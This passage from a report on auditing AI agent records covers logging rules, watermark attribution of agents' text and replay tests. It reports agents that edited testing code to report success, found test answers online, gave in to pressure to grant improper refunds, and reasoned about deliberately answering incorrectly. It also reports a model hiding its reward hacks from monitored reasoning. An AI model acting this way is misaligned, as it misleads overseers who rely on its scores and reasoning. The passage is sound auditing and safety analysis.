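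The framework also covers only rules that software can check mechanically. Nian and colleagues exclude, for example, a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, because somebody has to judge what would identify one. The question "Why did the assistant reject this claim?" isn't about a rule, so the insurer's log could score perfectly on all five dimensions and still not contain the answer.

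The researchers treat privacy as a limit on how operators collect and keep evidence, not as a sixth dimension of the framework. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but haven't established which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. They also haven't measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

### Recovering information without the logs

Nian and colleagues tested what an auditor can recover from an AI system's final text when the logs are gone. Their method, which the operator must set up beforehand, uses software that slightly changes each agent's next-token probabilities as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later score short stretches of the text against each pattern to find where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

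In experiments with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent, and the stretches it found overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%. In a test that removed every label identifying an agent, its success rate was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. An auditor could hardly use those results to blame one agent, because the method was wrong about three times out of four.

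The insurer might use one agent to read the policy, another to check the weather and a third to combine their work into a letter. If only the letter survived, the hidden patterns could suggest which agent had written the sentence about a slow leak. They couldn't show whether a person had approved closing the claim, because that information was never in the letter. To embed the patterns, the insurer would need control over how the model picks its tokens, which customers of hosted models usually lack.

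The researchers scrambled the boundaries between agents' contributions and replaced sensitive details with placeholders, but they didn't test the method against someone deliberately trying to remove the patterns. So it may help after an accident, but it's a poor substitute for a log in a dispute where somebody has a motive to hide the truth.

### What scores had hidden

The best evidence for keeping more than the rules require comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who searched agents' logs for problems that didn't show in their test scores. Some scores were too high because agents found the answers to security tests in online blogs or changed the testing code so that it reported success. Other scores were too low, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of tasks, which a scoring bug reduced by 16%.

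Half of the 50 tasks in the airline customer service test turned out to be faulty. The researchers scored 13 models by how often they could be expected to succeed at the same task five times in a row. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks, but 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. To find the faults, the researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed relatively often. They then used a language model to review the instructions, log and expected answer for each case, and checked its conclusions by hand.

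They also used the logs to check how often the agent broke the airline's policy under pressure, which couldn't be determined from the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. A language model read the conversations and identified those in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores on the test.

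Both models are old now, but the example still shows what a rule-based record can leave out. A log of tool calls and approvals might be enough to prove that a refund broke the policy, but it wouldn't show that the customer had talked the agent into it. An airline that didn't know this might fix the wrong problem.

How much of the log an auditor needs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues say that an analyst who wants to know what an agent was capable of may need only its actions, but one who suspects cheating also needs all its instructions. In the insurer's case, the tool calls alone show that the assistant closed the claim before it wrote the letter. But the auditor needs the system prompt to tell whether closing the claim first broke an instruction.

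A larger record also takes longer to read. Language models can search long logs, but they make mistakes, and reading a million-token log repeatedly is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task it records, and that reading a few logs closely often reveals more than extra test runs.

These findings give the insurer a strong reason to keep whole conversations, at least for decisions customers are likely to dispute. The text takes up little space, and questions about persuasion or a misleading note usually come up only after something has gone wrong. The list of rules is still useful as a minimum, because even a complete transcript may lack an approval a supervisor gave in a separate program.

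### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

Even a complete transcript may not explain a decision, because the model's written reasoning can leave out what mattered. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing the task as its developers intended. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

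*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

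In a similar run, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any model Google released, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often commercial models hide their reasons.

Models can also leave reasoning unwritten without any such penalty. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

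Saved reasoning is still useful because what it does mention can be revealing. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 generated reasoning that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should "intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3's reasoning included the option of underperforming, but its answer was honest, so the answer alone would not have shown this.

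An auditor should therefore take seriously any influence that a model's reasoning mentions, but shouldn't conclude much from what it leaves out. The insurer's model might discuss only the clause about slow leaks, even if the note about damp had changed its decision. Google found the unmentioned hacks by looking at the solutions, and the insurer's auditor could likewise look at what the assistant did. If it rejected similar claims far more often when its memory contained a note about damp, that would be better evidence of the note's influence than anything in its reasoning.

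### Testing a record by replaying it

An insurer can check whether its records are complete enough to replay, though it can't check in advance whether they will explain every decision. Researchers test web archives this way by counting the requests that fail during replay or by using FidEx to compare what a page's scripts did at capture and at replay. The insurer could apply both ideas to its assistant. This suggestion combines web archivists' methods with existing recorders for agents, and nobody appears to have tried it as a routine check on a company's records.

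Each night, the insurer would pick 300 of the day's runs at random and replay them on a separate machine with no network connection. The recorder would supply the saved replies from the model and the tools. The insurer would count the requests that had no saved reply and the saved replies that the harness never requested. It would also compare the prompts, tool calls, database changes and letters with the originals, because a replay can receive every saved reply and still differ from the original run.

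Most of the necessary software exists. For instance, the TRACE system that Hagar used for the election experiments can give an agent fixed results for each search and predetermined replies from the model, so a whole experiment can run offline.

If the insurer replays a run soon after capture, it may be able to repair the record. The weather site may still have the same version of a missing page that night, and the model's provider may still have its copy of any missing prompts. The insurer can also fix the recorder before it misses the same item in thousands of other runs.

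But an early replay can hide gaps in the record, because little has changed since the original run. If the recorder didn't save the date, for instance, a replay on the same evening will still get the right one, so the test machine's clock should be set wrong, perhaps by eight months. For the same reason, the test machine should have access only to the copies in the record, not to the insurer's current policy index or customer database.

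The count of unmatched requests can miss some gaps and include harmless ones. The insurer's run has seven main requests, four to the model and three to tools. If a strict recorder stops at the first mismatch, it reports one gap even if all seven requests would have failed. To find the others, the insurer could let a second replay continue by returning the saved replies in their original order, and use it only to look for gaps. Some gaps are harmless. For example, the harness may send usage statistics to a monitoring service whose reply never affects the claim. The insurer could leave such traffic out, much as Jawa discards code that can't work in an archive. It should list these exceptions before the test, or it may be tempted to explain away real faults afterwards.

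A random sample of 300 runs is large enough to detect common faults. If 1% of runs have a gap, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the fault affects only one run in 10,000, the chance of finding it on any given night is about 3%. Rare events, such as a payments request that times out, may matter most in a dispute, so the insurer should also replay every run that contains one.

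The test would still miss anything the model's provider added or did on its own servers, because the saved reply already reflects it and every request would still have a match. The test also can't show that the insurer has kept the right weights, since the model never runs.

It would also miss some fields that auditors need. Suppose a supervisor approved the rejection in a separate program, and the harness received only a signal to continue. The run would replay perfectly without recording the supervisor's name or what the supervisor had read. The insurer could catch this by checking the same 300 runs against its list of rules and the fields each rule requires. But a rule-based record could include every approval and still lack the weather page needed for replay.

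A false record can also pass if it is consistent, for example if the harness altered the weather page before the recorder saved it. The test follows only the path the assistant originally took, so a record that passes may still contain no reply to a different search that the auditor wants to try.
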